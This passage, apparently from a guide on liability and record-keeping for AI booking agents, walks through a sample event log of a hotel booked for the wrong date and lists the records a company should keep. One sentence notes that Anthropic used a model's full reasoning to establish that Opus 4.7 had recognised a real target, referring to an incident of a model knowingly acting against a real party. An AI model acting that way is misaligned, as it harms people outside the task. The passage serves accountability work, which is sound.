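People with no contract, such as the owners of a breached website, need more protection. They had no say in how the developer and the tester divided the work, so they should be able to claim the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide the cost between them.

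### The records for one booking

After an asynchronous booking goes wrong, the order of events is hard to reconstruct from memory. The most useful record is a single log of the model's calls, the application's jobs and the traveller's decisions, all timed by the same clock. For the Lisbon hotel, it might read:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The traveller approves a room from 12 November for 354 euros |
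| 10:00:04 | The application delivers the result of an older search for 19 November |
| 10:00:07 | The model writes a booking call for 19 November |
| 10:00:08 | The application starts the job without comparing the dates |
| 10:00:11 | The hotel confirms a non-refundable booking from 19 November |
| 10:25:00 | The traveller reports the wrong date |
| 10:32:00 | The company acknowledges the mistake and asks the hotel for a refund |

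The log shows that the application made the booking and could have prevented it. It also suggests that the model mixed up two results, because the old one entered its context three seconds before the call. Without that delivery time, the company couldn't tell whether the model had done that or made up a date.

To answer the other questions, the company needs to keep more than the log:

- the approval record, a copy of the screen the traveller saw and any later withdrawal, to show what the traveller authorised;
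- the exact call, the request the application sent and the hotel's reply, with the call ID, the idempotency key and the hotel's reference tying them together;
- the versions of the model, prompt, tool definitions and checks in use at the time, and a record of who approved any change to the limits;
- the terms between the company and the traveller, the hotel, the provider and anyone else who ran a tool, as they stood on the day of the booking;
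- the time at which someone at the company first knew of the problem, when it told each affected party, through which channel and whether anyone acknowledged the message.

The last item would have mattered in the Medicare case. A message to a general inbox proves that OpenAI sent a warning, but not that anyone responsible read it. The travel company should keep an emergency contact for each hotel and airline it deals with, and call if nobody replies.

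The company can't rely on the provider to keep its share of the evidence. OpenAI's 30-day storage is too short, because a claim under the Product Liability Directive can come three years after the victim learns of the damage, and sometimes later. The company should save its own copies of the calls and results. It usually can't save the model's full reasoning, because the provider often shows customers only a summary. Anthropic used the full reasoning to establish that Opus 4.7 had recognised a real target. After a serious incident, the company should ask the provider at once to preserve it, preferably under a clause agreed in advance.

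These records contain personal data, so the company shouldn't keep everything forever. It can replace the passport number with a reference to the traveller's profile, limit who can open the log and set a deletion date based on how long a claim remains possible. The log should accept new entries but no edits, so that a correction appears beside the original. Before launch, someone who didn't build the assistant should try to answer all four questions from the records of one test booking.
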